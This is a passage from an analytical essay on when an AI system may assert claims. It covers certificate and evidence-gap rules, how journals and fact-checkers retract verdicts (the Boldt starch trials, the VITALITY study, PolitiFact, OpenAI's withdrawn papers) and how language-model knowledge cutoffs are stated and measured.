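Then there is a procedure that decides p for every case in the scope and produces the evidence each time.

To prove this, we run the system on an arbitrary case. By the first assumption, it returns a verdict. By the second, its log contains an adequate certificate for that verdict. The log is finite and an auditor can check each entry, so searching it must find the certificate. The required procedure is therefore to run the system and then search its log.

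The proof is short because the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion, and Jülich considers the lemma important for what it rules out. If no procedure can settle every case with evidence, no system can satisfy both assumptions. In September 2026, for example, a system guaranteed to give a proved answer to every open question about fast multiplication would have had to solve all of them. Its developer could drop the certificates, treat every failure to prove a claim as a refutation, exclude the hard questions, or allow "undetermined" as an answer, which is the option Jülich chooses.

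He does not apply the lemma to the corruption case. A committee's finding can meet a public standard without proving that the exchange took place, so the second assumption may fail there.

The lemma also suggests caution about systems that rarely answer "undetermined". Suppose two operators report the same drop in "undetermined" answers. One obtained records that settled open cases, while the other excluded every case that needs a congressional finding. Only the first operator's system can justify more verdicts than before.

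### Claims sized to the evidence

Li addresses a different failure, in which a system has some evidence and claims too much on the strength of it. A scientific claim, on this account, has four parts: a hypothesis, a strength, a boundary (the populations or conditions it covers) and a modal status such as "possible", "supported" or "demonstrated". Evidence E licenses claim C under this condition:

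E ⊩ C if and only if Sup(E, C) ⪰ Req(C)

Here Req(C) is the support that C requires, Sup(E, C) is the support that E gives C, and ⪰ means "covers". Req and Sup both depend on the field, and Sup also depends on the evaluator, which may be an experiment, a proof checker or a human reviewer. A licence does not guarantee that C is true, and new evidence can take it away.

Requirements and support are profiles with several entries, such as independence, replication and effect size. For auditing, a field can convert them into single numbers with a scoring function s and calculate the *claim-evidence gap*:

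gap = s(Req(C)) − s(Sup(E, C))

A positive gap means the claim is too strong. Li calls the excess "epistemic debt". Researchers can eliminate it by gathering more evidence or by weakening or narrowing the claim. The system should report the strongest version of the claim that the evidence licenses. If several versions qualify and none is stronger than the others, the field's conventions determine which to report.

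The system has to state a *non-claim* alongside the licensed claim. A non-claim is a stronger statement that the evidence does not license. For example, Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that generates hypotheses, proposed existing drugs as treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia. The licensed claim is that selected candidates showed anti-tumour activity in specific cell lines, and the non-claim is that they are clinically validated treatments. Li applies the same rule to titles, figures and press releases, because a paper's headline can imply more than any of its sentences assert.

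Li cites A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, as a real example of a claim that was narrowed. The laboratory became known for discovering 43 new materials after *Nature* published its results in 2023, and the journal issued a correction in 2026. Li concludes that, despite the correction, the laboratory did make a set of target compounds under stated criteria, but that calling them new depends on corrected identification of their structures, checks against existing databases and independent review.

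For everyday reporting, Li offers a ladder of seven levels, from a bare hypothesis (level 0) through computational support (1), experimental support (2), independent replication (3), causal mechanism (4) and general knowledge (5) to practical application (6). Each field has to adapt it. A randomised drug trial, for instance, tests causation before it has been replicated, but the ladder places causation above replication. Li also runs a simulation in which better calibration reduces overclaiming. This provides no evidence that the method works, because the simulation's parameters are invented and its "perfect" setting rules out overclaiming by definition.

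### A claim that grows and shrinks

The two rules treat changing evidence differently. Suppose the original claim is "Independent trials show that the drug lowers blood pressure". An operator following the certificate rule declares that two independent trials are needed to assert it. A field following Li's rule places the claim at level 3 and uses the level numbers as scores.

| Event | Status under the certificate rule | Strongest licensed claim | Gap for the original claim |
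|---|---|---|---|
| A computer model predicts the effect | Undetermined | "A model predicts the effect" (level 1) | 2 |
| A first trial finds it | Undetermined | "One trial found the effect" (level 2) | 1 |
| A second, independent trial finds it | Asserted | The original claim (level 3) | 0 |
| The journal retracts the second trial | Undetermined | "One trial found the effect" (level 2) | 1 |
| The journal retracts the first trial | Undetermined | "A model predicts the effect" (level 1) | 2 |

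The final retraction doesn't change the second column, but under Li's rule the user learns that the last trial has also been retracted. In terms of the four responses to new evidence, the certificate rule makes the system withdraw the claim, while Li's rule makes it qualify the claim step by step. Neither rule makes the system deny the claim, and Li gives no separate rule for denial.

A developer could combine Jülich's and Li's rules. Jülich's allows an "undetermined" answer to include descriptive statements if certificates support them, and Li's could supply the wording. After the first retraction, the system might say that the question is undetermined, that one trial found an effect, and that no valid independent trial has confirmed it.

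### Cost, silence and the choice of standard

Producing certificates takes work, and Jülich accepts that systems without them will always be cheaper to run. Methods that guarantee bounds on a large neural network's output also tend to give wide ranges, which would lead to many "undetermined" answers. He replies that an ordinary model can draft the text while a separate gate checks its flat claims, and that some checks are simple, such as looking up a name in an authenticated register. This is convincing for forms and templates. In open conversation, though, the gate first has to identify every claim a sentence makes, and Jülich says he has not solved that problem.

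Withholding claims too often also does harm. A benefits office may have to decide a case by a legal deadline while its system still answers "undetermined". Jülich would separate what the system may say from what the office does, so that a human reviewer or a legal presumption, like the presumption of innocence in court, can decide the case. People with poor documentation would receive "undetermined" more often than others, and he wants operators to monitor this and give those people a quick route to review.

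A permanent "undetermined" can also harm a named person. The open allegation against Fable is almost impossible to refute, so an innocent official might appear to be under suspicion for years. Jülich suggests also judging a narrower allegation that names one act and one transfer, which the system can deny as soon as evidence refutes any one of its conditions. Silence is less of a problem under Li's rule, which always licenses some statement, even if only that a hypothesis remains a proposal.

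The conflict status is open to abuse because anyone who gets an adequate contrary certificate into the record can force the system to withdraw a well-supported claim until some authority resolves the dispute. Jülich recognises this danger and proposes limits on repeated challenges, but a single challenge may be enough to force a withdrawal.

Choosing the standard is harder still. In Jülich's example, a citizen accepts the committee's finding and then asks who set the threshold at $500,000. If the threshold had been $800,000, it would have fallen within the range of $760,000–840,000, and the same evidence would have left the claim undetermined. Jülich assigns such choices to legal, democratic or professional bodies, and Li leaves them to each scientific field. Publishing the threshold gives the citizen something definite to challenge, but it doesn't make the threshold right, and a corrupt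 committee could satisfy the declared standard with a false finding.

More evidence would not settle what the standard should be. Wright (2012) doubts that purely epistemic grounds can justify any voluntary public act, including assertion. The earlier formula for choosing a probability threshold supports his doubt, since it depends on how much harm a false assertion would do. Whoever sets the standard is deciding which people mistakes will harm, and a developer has an interest in that decision.

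### Whether a good track record is enough

People trust a thermometer's reading without needing reasons for it, so it is reasonable to ask why a reliable AI system should have to give grounds for its claims. Suppose later investigations have confirmed 980 of a system's 1,000 verdicts on corruption allegations. Someone who thinks reliability is sufficient would accept the next verdict too, and would object that a certificate rule suppresses many true answers to prevent a few false ones.

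Jülich answers that statistical guarantees usually describe a class of cases, while a verdict concerns a single case. If Fable's case is among the 2% of failures, the 98% success rate gives him nothing to rebut. The same problem arises in Williamson's lottery argument.

Changes in the public record are another reason to list the grounds for each verdict. When the court annuls the committee's finding, the operator can use the list to identify which verdicts to withdraw. The system's success rate is no help here because it barely changes. The operator could instead rerun every question after each change, but this helps only if the annulment affects the system's answers, which only experiments can establish.

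Li treats an evaluator's strength as the product of its reliability, its independence from the system that produced the claim, and its contact with the world. A model that grades its own work is therefore a weak evaluator, however consistent its grades are.

Even when a system shows its grounds for a claim, their value as evidence depends on reliability. The committee's finding counts as evidence only because people expect such committees to be right most of the time, and a certificate scheme whose verdicts were often false would deserve no trust. Jülich allows a certificate to include a measured error rate if the declared rules specify what follows from it. The remaining dispute is whether a track record can be enough by itself. It can be for a spam filter, because each mistake is small and users soon notice it. For an accusation against a named person, requiring the system to show its grounds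 seems worthwhile even if it must sometimes withhold judgment, although Jülich doesn't estimate how often a working system would have to answer "undetermined".

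## How science and fact-checking withdraw published verdicts

In Jülich's example, the corruption claim loses its support when a court annuls the committee's finding, although nobody has refuted the claim. Journal editors face the same problem when a published paper turns out to be unreliable, and they handle it with a small set of formal notices. Many editors follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body that issued a new version of its retraction guidelines on 4 September 2025.

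### From a correction to a removal

COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) describe retraction as a way to alert readers to articles so flawed that nobody can rely on their findings. The flaw may come from honest error or misconduct, and the aim is to correct the literature, "not to punish the authors". Retraction withdraws a finding but doesn't show that it is false, since a trial with fabricated data may have reported the right answer by luck. Editors can also take milder or more drastic action.

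| Notice | When an editor uses it | What happens to the published claims |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A small error leaves the conclusions intact | They stand, with a detail changed |
| Expression of concern | Doubts are serious and credible, but the evidence is inconclusive | They stand for now, with a warning |
| Retraction | Clear evidence shows unreliable findings or serious misconduct | The journal withdraws them but leaves the text readable |
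| Retraction with replacement | An honest error changes the results, but the underlying research is sound | The journal withdraws them and publishes a corrected version |
| Removal | Leaving the text online would break the law or endanger someone | The journal takes the text down and leaves a notice |

Replacement suits mistakes such as a wrong calculation or a misclassified group of patients. According to *La retractación de artículos científicos*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors allows replacement after a new review if the journal explains what went wrong and what it changed.

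Journals can retract papers for many reasons besides false data. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* lists plagiarism, duplicate publication, unethical research, compromised peer review, undisclosed conflicts of interest and unverifiable authorship. Editors should also retract a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question by a stated method, if its conclusions rely on content that a journal has corrected or retracted. Doyle's truth maintenance program would trace this reliance automatically, but journals have no such program, so a person has to notice it.

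The editor makes the final decision, even when the publisher has carried out the investigation, unless the editor has a conflict of interest. COPE wants editors to publish the notice as soon as they are convinced that the paper is seriously flawed. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* adds that editors should not wait for uncooperative authors or for the outcome of a university's investigation. COPE sets no deadline. Its chair, Nancy Chescheir, explained that some investigations need much more time than others. Andrew Grey, a researcher in Auckland whose work has led to many retractions, finds the guidance too vague and thinks a notice should appear within a few weeks of the decision.

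If an investigation will take several months, COPE recommends an expression of concern in the meantime. The editor can later clear the paper, correct or retract it, or report that the concerns could not be resolved, in which case the notice may stay permanently. *Science* issued such a notice for a widely reported 2024 study in which conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by an average of 20%. Retraction Watch reports that the researchers had found inconsistencies in their own data and that, by their account, a reanalysis still supported the findings. A system that cites the study can still use the result but should mention the notice.

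Publishers sometimes retract hundreds of papers at once because they come from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent articles. These batches can include papers by honest authors. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) now advises editors to offer such authors a new review of their article before the retraction notice appears. This addresses part of Jülich's objection to judging a single case by the reliability of its class, but only for authors who come forward.

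### Why a retracted paper stays online

A withdrawn paper should stay available because readers of the papers that cite it need to find out what it claimed and why the journal withdrew it. Researchers who want to measure the damage also need the text. According to Scholastica, which makes software for journals, the usual practice under COPE's rules is to keep the original in place under a visible banner, with permanent links between it and the retraction notice.

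Library catalogues, search engines and databases keep their own records of a paper, separate from the publisher's page, so people may use invalidated work because one site marks it and another doesn't. To prevent this, the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), a US standards body, wrote *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern* (2024), known as CREC, with funding from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. It covers how publishers should create, share and display the data that mark a paper's status. According to Retraction Watch's *How you can help improve the visibility of retractions* (2024), 26 representatives from across the industry spent two years on it. Compliance is voluntary, and NISO calls every element "discretionary".

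Much of this information passes through Crossref, a non-profit organisation that registers permanent identifiers for scholarly works. Publishers place its Crossmark button on article pages and in PDF files. A reader who clicks it learns whether the publisher has registered a correction or retraction. Even in a PDF saved years ago, the button leads to the current status. The service works only if the publisher registers the change and the reader clicks the button.

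Crossref also owns the Retraction Watch Database, which journalists started because publishers' records were incomplete. It held more than 58,000 retractions in April 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025). Each entry includes the reason for the retraction, which affects how much of the finding can still be trusted.

### The starch trials

Hydroxyethyl starch is a synthetic fluid that doctors infuse to restore blood volume in critically ill patients. Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist, was among its most prolific researchers, and his misconduct came to light in 2010. *Renal outcomes and mortality following hydroxyethyl starch resuscitation of critically ill patients*, a review by Ryan Zarychanski of the University of Manitoba and his colleagues in *Open Medicine*, included seven studies that Boldt had co-authored. The journal's editors put a warning in the title and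 advised readers to interpret the review "with extreme caution" until a new analysis appeared.

Zarychanski's team published a larger review in *JAMA* in February 2013, covering 38 randomised trials that compared starch with other fluids. The team pooled the results of the 35 trials that reported deaths, once with Boldt's seven trials and once without them. HealthDay's *IV hydroxyethyl starch not OK in critically ill patients* gives both results as risk ratios, where a ratio above 1 means more deaths among patients who received starch.

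| Trials pooled | Patients | Risk ratio for death (95% interval) | Difference per 1,000 patients (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 10,880 | 1.07 (1.00 to 1.14) | 12 more deaths (3 fewer to 27 more) |
| The 28 without Boldt | 10,290 | 1.09 (1.02 to 1.17) | 15 more deaths (0.2 to 30 more) |

Excluding Boldt's seven trials hardly changed the estimate, because they contributed only 590 patients. But before the exclusion, the interval for the risk ratio just touched 1 and the interval for the difference in deaths included zero, so a careful reader would have hesitated to say that starch increases deaths. After the exclusion, the result supported that claim by the usual 5% standard, and the Centre for Reviews and Dissemination's *Hydroxyethyl starch more harm than good* found "clear evidence" of increased risk. Removing evidence therefore gave people the right to assert that starch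 increases deaths. The claim that starch is safe now had less support than before researchers ran any of the trials, because the unfavourable trials by other teams remained.

The conclusion about deaths is still fragile. The wider ALL-IN interval described earlier would run from roughly 0.98 to 1.21 for the 28 trials, so a system using that stricter test could not assert that starch increases deaths. The kidney results are firmer. Patients on starch were more likely to need treatment such as dialysis, with a risk ratio of 1.32 and a conventional interval from 1.15 to 1.50. The wider interval, roughly 1.08 to 1.62, still excludes 1. The team recommended against using starch for this purpose because of both kinds of harm, and a doctor can reasonably stop using a fluid on evidence too weak to assert outright that it kills. Most of the trials also had an unclear or high risk of bias, which removing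 Boldt's trials did not fix.

The reviewers excluded the seven trials by Boldt because of what a misconduct investigation had shown about him, although no journal had retracted them at the time. MDedge's *Hydroxyethyl starch riskier in acute fluid resuscitation* explains that the trials dated from before 1999, the investigation's cutoff. A truth maintenance system could do the same if all seven trials depended on a shared node, "Boldt's data are genuine". A system that checked only for retraction notices would have kept the trials and reported the weaker result.

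### What happens when reviewers remove retracted trials

*Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), the first VITALITY study, published in *The BMJ*, measured how often retractions change a conclusion. The researchers took 1,330 retracted randomised trials from the Retraction Watch Database and searched the papers that cited them for systematic reviews that had pooled their results. They found 847 such reviews, containing 4,095 meta-analyses. Sixty trained volunteers extracted the data in two independent groups. The researchers reproduced the original results of 3,902 meta-analyses, then removed the retracted trials and ran each analysis again.

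| Change after removal | Share of meta-analyses (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| The effect changed direction | 8.4% (6.8 to 10.1) |
| Statistical significance appeared or disappeared | 16.0% (14.2 to 17.9) |
| Either of these | 20.6% (18.5 to 22.8) |
| Both of these | 3.9% (2.5 to 5.2) |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% (13.5 to 17.9) |

About four in five meta-analyses therefore kept both their direction and their significance. A typical one included six trials, one of them retracted. A change in direction was more likely when there was less other evidence, and the odds with ten studies were 2.6 times those with twenty or more. Results about harms changed direction more often than results about benefits (11.6% against 8.0%), which is a problem for anyone who relies on a review to establish that a treatment is safe.

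The researchers' examples show why a system shouldn't respond to every change the same way. The nausea and dizziness results are risk ratios, and the walking result is a difference between averages.

| Comparison and outcome | With retracted trials | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Droperidol against granisetron, nausea | 1.36 (1.05 to 1.77), 19 trials | 0.94 (0.67 to 1.33), 3 trials |
| Placebo against droperidol, dizziness | 1.01 (0.40 to 2.54), 8 trials | No trials left |
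| ACE inhibitors against placebo, walking distance | 126 (−95 to 346), 4 trials | −47 (−71 to −24), 2 trials |

A system that had asserted that droperidol prevents nausea less well than granisetron should withdraw the claim. It should not assert the opposite, even though the estimate has moved to the other side of 1, because the new interval includes differences in both directions. It has no result left to report for dizziness. Only the walking result supports a new claim, that these blood pressure drugs shorten the distance patients can walk, and two trials are weak evidence for it.

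Xu and colleagues treated a meta-analysis with no remaining trials as a special case of a change in both direction and significance. Of the 4,095 meta-analyses, 205 had no remaining trials. Many of the 218 meta-analyses that changed in both respects may therefore have lost all their evidence, which justifies withdrawing a conclusion but not reversing it.

The researchers also did not test how often removing the same number of sound trials would change the results, and removing any trial from a small meta-analysis can do that. A changed result does not prove that the earlier one was wrong. The percentages measure how much the published conclusions depended on retracted trials, which an AI system needs to know before it repeats those conclusions.

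Some of the contaminated evidence reached doctors. The 218 meta-analyses came from 68 reviews, and 157 guidelines and similar documents used evidence from those reviews. That count doesn't show how many recommendations were wrong, because a guideline can cite a review without using the affected result, as happened in one of the paper's examples. The average of three contaminated reviews per retracted trial covers only the 312 trials that entered any meta-analysis. The searches found no meta-analysis that used the other 1,018.

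### Reviews with a date and a version

A conventional systematic review covers the evidence only up to its last search. In a living systematic review, reviewers keep searching, often every month, and add new studies as they appear. In Cochrane's library, each new version has its own citation and identifier and gives the date of its last search, while older versions remain available. A reader who quotes a version can use the search date to state which public record the conclusion rests on, and a later reader can check whether a newer version exists.

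Cochrane changed its verdict in this way in its living review of convalescent plasma, the blood plasma of people who have recovered from COVID-19. In July 2020 the reviewers were uncertain whether it helped patients in hospital. By May 2021, after large trials had reported results, they concluded with high certainty that it did not reduce deaths among people with moderate to severe disease. The later verdict replaced the earlier one, which needed no retraction because reporting uncertainty in July 2020 was not a mistake.

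A monthly search for new trials does not by itself reveal that an old one has been retracted, so reviewers also have to keep rechecking the status of every study they have included. Xu and colleagues describe Cochrane reviews that dropped retracted trials in an update, after which journals retracted other trials in the same reviews. Nearly 17% of the meta-analyses in their sample came from Cochrane reviews, so retracted trials can remain in reviews even where there is a strong culture of updating. They suggest that reviewers plan in advance how to handle retractions and screen trials for signs of fabrication without waiting for a notice. The searching also takes staff and money, and when a team stops, its review goes out of date like any other. If the page clearly gives the last search date, readers can at least see how old the verdict is.

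### Three verdicts taken back in public

Fact-checkers hedge their verdicts less than most scientists do. In September 2020 PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, examined the virologist Li-Meng Yan's televised claim that the COVID-19 virus was made in a laboratory. It gave the claim its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire". In May 2021 it withdrew the rating and removed the article from its database. PolitiFact explained in an editor's note that it had relied on researchers who said that nobody could have manipulated the virus, and that more scientists now disputed this. By then it considered the claim unsupported by evidence and in dispute.

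This was a withdrawal in the strict sense, because PolitiFact stopped calling the claim false without calling it true. The original article stayed online in an archive with the note at the top, so anyone who followed an old link could read both. People who read the article in 2020 and never returned to it would have learned of the change only from news coverage. The note also covers less than many of them may have assumed, because Yan claimed that scientists had made the virus, and the escape of a natural virus from a laboratory would not prove her right. PolitiFact could have avoided the reversal by saying in 2020 only that the evidence did not support her claim, which is the weaker verdict it adopted in 2021.

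A claim about GPT-5, an OpenAI model, was refuted much faster in October 2025. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left behind hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which are open. Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten of these problems and made progress on eleven more. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers.

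Weil's claim was false when he made it, and the evidence against it was already public. If the right to assert a claim depends on evidence the speaker should have looked up, Weil never had that right. Unlike PolitiFact, OpenAI's researchers had grounds for a denial, and they acknowledged that the model had found existing papers rather than produced new proofs. Some of Weil's colleagues revised their posts, but he deleted his, so anyone who returned to it would have found neither the claim nor an explanation. Nobody had a way to notify everyone who had repeated the news. The label on Bloom's site caused part of the confusion, and "no solution known to the editor, October 2025" would have been harder to misread. The claim about GPT-5 is still false, even though an unreleased OpenAI model produced results on hundreds of unsolved problems a year later.

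OpenAI handled the withdrawal of 7 October 2026 more like a journal. It withdrew the manuscript with the sign error and the two that depended on it. Each still carries a notice explaining the gap, and Retraction Watch links to a public history file in which OpenAI announced the change. At the same time, OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts to state more clearly their assumptions and the papers they depend on, which will make the next error easier to trace. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspects there are more errors to find.

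People who look at the repository can see all this, but a copy downloaded on 6 October carries no warning. According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it cannot repair. The report also describes a protest by an independent group of professional mathematicians, who called the posting of more than 700 documents at once a display of power rather than of scholarship. Outsiders cannot check a release of that size in a day, and even good withdrawal notices cover only the errors somebody has found.

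### Notices that come late or never

OpenAI took less than a day to withdraw its claim, while the trials in the VITALITY study had been in print for a median of 21.3 months when journals retracted them, and a quarter for about seven and a half years or longer. OpenAI's case was easier because it was both author and publisher and faced a definite mathematical mistake. Authors alone initiated 9.2% of the trial retractions. In most of the others, a journal had to establish the problem, sometimes while the authors resisted.

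Boldt's papers show how long retraction can take. Retraction Watch's *Now, 240* reports that journals were still retracting his work in 2026, when the total reached 240. In February of that year, the *European Journal of Anaesthesiology* withdrew eight articles that its editors had specifically exempted from retraction 15 years earlier. One was from 1987, when Boldt worked at the University of Giessen. The university had recommended in 2018 that journals retract every article for which he was responsible. Researchers had cited another of the eight, a 2009 trial report, 62 times since 2011, although the absence of a retraction notice was not evidence that it was sound.

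Several of the recent notices concern review articles that relied on retracted studies. Martin Tramèr, who edited the journal during the original scandal, asks whether editors need to purge every sentence Boldt wrote, and why they should retract a narrative review so many years later for citing a few bad papers. His objection is reasonable for letters and passing citations, but a reader who commented on the article counts about 30 reviews in which Boldt used his own fraudulent studies to argue that starch was safe. Those reviews have no more support than the studies did. COPE's test is whether the conclusions rely on the retracted content, and editors who apply it can distinguish these reviews well from articles that only cite a retracted study in passing.

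Systematic reviews often fail to reflect retractions of the trials they include. Xu and colleagues found 847 reviews that included retracted trials, and 38% of these reviews appeared after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials. Their authors could have checked the trial's status before publishing. The other reviews came out before any retraction, so their authors needed someone to tell them later. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites an estimate that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. A doctor who reads only the review will not see a notice attached to the trial, and the retracted text may by then also be in an AI model's training data.

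Many unreliable papers never receive a notice. In *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, researchers identified 243 articles with image problems among animal studies of bleeding around the brain. By the end of July 2025, journals had corrected 55 of them and retracted 19. In one article, the publisher replaced an image without announcing it and added a correction notice only months later, after the researchers complained. For a dated record, a silent change is worse than a late one, because two people can cite the same paper but describe different evidence.

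In another example from starch research, two versions of one study contained different data. The version published in *Critical Care* listed 8 patients who needed treatment such as dialysis. According to *Reporting bias in trials of volume resuscitation with hydroxyethyl starch*, an earlier manuscript, submitted elsewhere, contained the full data, with 82 such patients across the whole cohort. A meta-analysis and a European consensus statement both cited the published version. An AI system that waited for retractions would have had no reason to doubt that version.

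### Retractions that leave the finding standing

Editors retract papers for many reasons, so a retraction can be justified without being strong evidence that the result is false. *Follow-up investigation of ethics approvals and regulatory compliance* reports that an investigation of ethics approvals at the IHU-Mi, a research institute in Marseille, led to 64 retractions and 270 expressions of concern. Research without valid approval wrongs its participants, but its measurements may still be accurate. But missing approval can also be the first visible sign of more serious misconduct. The reader who commented on Boldt's case notes that the editors who issued the first large batch of retractions had checked only for ethics approval. The hospital's full report later described missing patient records and evidence of fraud.

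Undisclosed conflicts of interest give a reason to suspect bias but don't show that it occurred. Editors often respond with an expression of concern and take no further action. *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest* found that only 22.7% of these notices led to a retraction, and its data didn't show what happened to the rest. An AI system that treats every expression of concern as temporary may wait indefinitely for an outcome.

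Some retractions are disputed. A journal retracted an influential 2000 review of the safety of the weedkiller glyphosate after allegations that people other than the named authors had ghostwritten parts of it. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, a group that includes members of the journal's own editorial board calls for the decision to be reversed. They object that New York Medical College had earlier looked into the allegations and found no support for them, and that the journal's other editors did not sign the retraction notice. Their editorial gives one side of the case, but a system can report the retraction and the dispute without settling either. It can look to other studies for evidence on whether glyphosate is safe, since that does not depend on who wrote the review.

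Keeping or removing trials retracted for reasons unrelated to their data can change the result of a meta-analysis. In the VITALITY figures, removing trials retracted for data problems changed the direction of the effect in 8.5% of meta-analyses, and removing those retracted for other reasons did so in 8.0%. A reviewer who excludes every retracted trial will therefore sometimes change a conclusion by discarding sound measurements, and one who keeps those without a known data problem will sometimes keep a trial whose fraud nobody has uncovered yet. Reporting both results, as Zarychanski's team did for Boldt's trials, lets the reader see whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

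Fabricated data bring a study's likelihood ratio back to 1, while an undisclosed conflict of interest should move it only part of the way. If a journal retracts a paper because its authors had already published the same trial elsewhere, the first paper still supports the finding as strongly as before. A system that had counted the two papers as separate studies, each favouring the claim 3 to 1, has to divide its odds by three, but a system that had recognised them as one trial can keep its verdict.

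## Knowledge cutoffs: how they are stated, measured and patched

A system can adjust its odds after a retraction only if it has information about the retraction. For a model that answers from its weights, this depends on its knowledge cutoff. Developers usually publish the cutoff as a single month, but a model's knowledge becomes sparser gradually, often long before that date.

### Two dates for one model

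People keep writing about an event for years. A model whose training data end in June 2026 may have learned about a 2016 event from ten years of articles, but about a May 2026 event from only a few weeks of early reports. The months just before the cutoff are therefore thinly covered even if the developer collected everything available. Web crawls also pick up a lot of old material, so a dataset gathered in one year may mostly describe earlier years.

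In late 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* distinguished two cutoffs. The reliable cutoff was the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and the training-data cutoff was the end of the broader range of data used. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had training data up to July 2025 but reliable knowledge only up to January 2025. It may answer a question about April 2025 correctly, but Anthropic doesn't vouch for the answer.

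In its Transparency Hub, which summarises each model's training and safety tests, Anthropic (2026) gave these dates as of 2 October:

| Claude model | Released | Reliable cutoff | Training-data cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | January 2025 | March 2025 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | January 2025 | July 2025 |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | May 2025 | May 2025 |
| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | January 2026 | Not stated |
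| Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 | June 2026 | January 2026 | Not stated |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | May 2026 | Not stated |
| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |

The distinction has become harder to use. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* gives one date, June 2026, for Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. It refers readers to the Transparency Hub for the two cutoffs behind that date, but the Hub's October report covers three of these models and gives neither cutoff for any of them.

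Anthropic's dates also conflict. The Hub puts Sonnet 4.6's reliable cutoff at May 2025, but the instructions Anthropic gives the model on its own website put it at the beginning of August. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says that both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had training data up to August 2025, while the Hub says May for both. A developer who wants to attach a record date to a verdict has to choose between these dates.

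### Measuring a cutoff from outside

Outsiders can estimate a model's cutoff by asking it about dated events and finding where its answers get worse. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMLagBench* with 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025. They grouped about 80,000 news items by topic, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions, and hand-picked those that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. One asks for the date of the actor Adan Canto's death.

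Each model had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". A second model scored the answers from 0 to 2 by how well they matched the reference answer, and its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions. The researchers then put the scores in order of event date and used an algorithm called PELT to find the dates at which the average changed abruptly. For changes in an average, such an algorithm typically chooses the number of breaks m and their positions to minimise

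Σ (score − average of its segment)² + βm.

Adding a break always improves the fit, so the penalty β stops the algorithm from adding one for every small fluctuation.

For Grok-4, a model from xAI, the average stayed near 1.7 until late 2024 and then fell sharply, consistent with xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 after February 2023 and to 0.05 after December 2024. The second drop fits Anthropic's reliable cutoff of January 2025, but the model also declined to answer almost half the questions about the 22 months before that drop.

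Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such early breaks reflect separate phases of training. That explanation seems incomplete, because at least eleven models from nine developers have their first break in the same fortnight of February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have changed their training at the same point. Harder questions after that date could cause a shared break, although Grok-4 had no trouble with them. The public web data that many developers use may also have become sparser.

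Some stated dates are too late. The researchers report that OpenAI gives July 2024 for its open model GPT-OSS-120B, but they measured a break at September 2023. Asking a model for its cutoff is also a poor way to find it. GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, and Grok-4's answer was about a year too early.

Measured cutoff dates can also be wrong. A model can guess the winner of a tennis semi-final correctly half the time, and the scoring model may accept a plausible falsehood, such as the statement that George Foreman, who died in March 2025, was still alive that year. More seriously, a model may have learned about later events but decline to discuss them because its developer trained it to respect a declared cutoff. The benchmark would then measure whether the model answers rather than what it has learned.

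Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give a possible example of a model trained on data from after its stated cutoff. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it knew of no meeting that year between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They accept that it may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. They argue that developers publish cutoffs to warn users when answers become unreliable, and do not guarantee that the model was trained on nothing later. The date may also cover only the main phase of training and leave out data that the developer collected afterwards.

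### An outdated limit with no sign of doubt

A wrong cutoff does little harm if the model recognises that a question depends on recent facts. Pęzik and colleagues describe a case in which Meta's Llama 3.1 70B didn't. They asked it indirectly whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The model cited American workplace standards with higher thresholds. It didn't mention that 15 had become the European Union's limit in February 2024, and it expressed no uncertainty about whether its information was current.

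The EU adopted the limit after Llama's cutoff, whether one uses Meta's date of December 2023 or the measured date a few months earlier, so the model could not have given the new figure from its weights. It could have named the country and the date of the rules it was using, and a European employer would then have known to look further. This is one anecdote about a model from 2024, so it can't show how often such mistakes happen. But the question contained no word like "current" or "latest" to mark it as time-sensitive, and many questions about doses, limits and legal duties also lack such words.

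### What models know and what they claim to know

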